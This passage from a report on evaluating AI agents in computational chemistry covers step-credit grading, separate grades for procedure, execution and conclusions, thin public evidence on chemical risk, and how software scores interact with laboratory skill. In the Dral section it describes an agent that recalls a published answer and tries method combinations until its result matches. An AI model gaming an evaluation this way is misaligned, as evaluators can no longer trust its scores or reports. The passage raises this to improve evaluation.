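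*ChemArgus* also gives credit for each step. Every problem is a chain of smaller questions, each with a list of points that the model can earn separately. In the water example, such a grader could withhold points for the choice of method and basis set even though the final number was right. It could also give partial credit to an agent whose only mistake was in the last subtraction.

To find out where chains break, Guo and colleagues tested the models in three ways. These are some of the scores when the models could see the images:

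| Model | Whole problem at once | One question at a time, keeping its own earlier answers | One question at a time, given the correct previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.5% | 58.5% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.2% | 28.8% | 30.4% |

The difference between the last two columns suggests how much a model loses by building on its own mistakes. For Claude Opus 5, the difference was 5.5 points, but it disappeared when the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions. The comparison is also imperfect because in the last version the model is given only the answer to the previous question, not the rest of its earlier work.

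A high step score can hide a fatal mistake, as partial credit can in ABC-Bench, so decisions about capability should be based on both the step score and the share of fully sound solutions. How close a nearly right solution is to success depends on whether a user could find and fix the bad step.

*ChemArgus* also has two limits as a template for testing agents. It gave the models no tools, so it doesn't measure how they use software. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the nine models tested, also judged all nine models' explanations, including its own. Guo and colleagues say that the judge's verdicts agreed well with human verdicts but give no figure, so readers can't estimate its rate of false passes or false fails.

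### Grading procedure, execution and conclusions separately

Dral, Nawaz and Ullah (2026), in *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine*, propose a scheme designed for agents that run chemistry software. An evaluator would ask whether the agent chose a valid procedure, whether it carried out the computation correctly, and whether its conclusions follow from what it computed. An outcome-only grader could pass all four of these runs on the water pair:

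| What the agent did | Procedure | Execution | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Hartree–Fock with a small basis set | Unsuitable | Correct | Right number, but unsupported |
| Used a suitable method but stopped before the calculation converged | Valid | Faulty | Unsupported |
| Used a suitable method, then claimed it had been proved accurate for every pair of molecules | Valid | Correct | Goes beyond the evidence |
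| Used an unusual but well-tested method and reported the result | Valid | Correct | Supported |

Only the last run is sound in every respect. Separate grades also show what to fix, because better software checks might prevent the second failure but would not prevent the first.

Dral and colleagues want agents to reproduce published studies, starting from the research question, with the original calculations as the reference. They argue that it doesn't matter whether a model has seen the published answer in training, because evaluators grade the calculation. This argument is only partly convincing, because an agent that remembers a published answer of 4.99 can try different combinations of method and basis set until the result matches, which favours combinations whose errors happen to cancel. Evaluators can look for abandoned attempts in the transcript, or ask for a second case whose answer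 has never been published. They would also have to accept valid procedures that differ from the published one.

Dral and colleagues have some evidence that procedure should be graded separately. Their first system, Aitomia, succeeded in 99.6% of single calculations that required little independence, but in only 70.9% and 45.6% of tasks that left more decisions to the agent. The developers tested this early system themselves, and Dral co-founded and partly owns the company that develops its successor, so an outside evaluation would be more persuasive.

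### Public evidence on chemical risk

Developers publish much less about chemistry than about biology. Anthropic's danger thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons together, but the automated tests it describes in most detail are biological. The most detailed public evidence on chemistry is the opinion of the three chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1, and two of them rated it favourably.

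With two favourable opinions out of three, the 95% confidence interval for the share of chemists who would give a favourable opinion runs from 9% to 99%. The evidence on biology is thin in places too, but it includes scores that are comparable across models, results from dozens of human participants and an exercise with five teams. The OpenAI tests described earlier also concern biology.

No developer appears to have published a false-pass or false-fail rate for its chemistry assessments. Only slightly more is public about biology. Anthropic says its DNA-design grader may make both kinds of error, but not how often.

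Developers may have good reasons for the difference. Detailed chemical tests could reveal dangerous information, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons measures damage against COVID-19, which probably directs attention towards diseases. The gap matters less for known chemical weapons, because Anthropic already treats its recent models as if they meet the threshold for known weapons. It matters more when the company says a model is below the threshold for new weapons, because that claim also covers chemistry.

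A developer could fill part of the gap without revealing anything sensitive by publishing its chemistry graders' error rates on harmless problems like the water and benzene pairs. Those rates might not hold on a confidential test, but they would show whether the graders can recognise errors that happen to cancel out or structures that are equivalent.

### Software scores and laboratory work

Even an accurate software score measures only the part of a project that happens on a computer. The survey by Dral and colleagues covers 61 agent systems that run chemical simulations and excludes laboratory robots. In the biology trial, access to AI models made no clear difference to whether novices completed the core laboratory tasks. The same may be true in chemistry, which also requires practical skill, but none of the public assessments described here includes a comparable trial.

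A simple calculation shows how the two parts interact. Suppose a student wants to make a better battery electrolyte and chooses a workable recipe 30% of the time alone and 60% of the time with an agent. The choice is useful only if the laboratory work then succeeds. If the two are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of their success rates:

| | Laboratory work succeeds 10% of the time | Laboratory work succeeds 90% of the time |
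|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 3% | 27% |
| With the agent, true rate of 60% | 6% | 54% |
| With the agent, score inflated to 75% | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| With the agent, score deflated to 45% | 4.5% | 40.5% |

The agent adds three percentage points for a student with poor laboratory skills, but the estimate would be 4.5 using the inflated score. For a skilled student, it adds 27 points, but the estimate would be 40.5 using the inflated score and 13.5 using the deflated one. Errors in the software score therefore have the largest absolute effect on estimates for people with good laboratory skills. In relative terms, the agent doubles the chance of success for both students, and the bias distorts that ratio equally. A developer that calls an uplift significant should say whether it means an absolute or a relative improvement.

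The calculation leaves out the laboratory attempts that good software could make unnecessary, a saving that grows when each attempt is slow or difficult. If one candidate electrolyte in 50 works, a chemist who tries them at random needs 50 attempts on average. If simulations can narrow the list so that one in ten works, the chemist needs only ten.

But the saving depends on whether the simulations are sound for the candidates being screened. The accepted binding energy is 3.13 kcal/mol for two ammonia molecules, which form a hydrogen bond, and 4.52 kcal/mol for benzene stacked on indole, a pair held together mainly by dispersion. A method that omits dispersion would probably rank the ammonia pair as more strongly bound. An agent using that method could pass a test on hydrogen-bonded molecules and then recommend that the chemist test the worst candidates first.

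If practical work is the limiting step, an inflated software score can lead a developer to restrict a model that would help very few people finish a project. A deflated score does less harm then, but the developer can't assume that practical work will always be the limiting step. A well-funded team may already have skilled chemists, and better instructions or laboratory robots could make the practical work easier for others.

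An evaluator who claims that a model is below a danger threshold should assume that the user can do the laboratory work, unless a trial with similar users has shown otherwise. Laboratory results are needed to claim that a model provides significant uplift in practice. A trial could randomly assign chemists to develop a harmless product, such as an electrolyte, with or without the agent. People who don't know which chemists had the agent would then measure the products.
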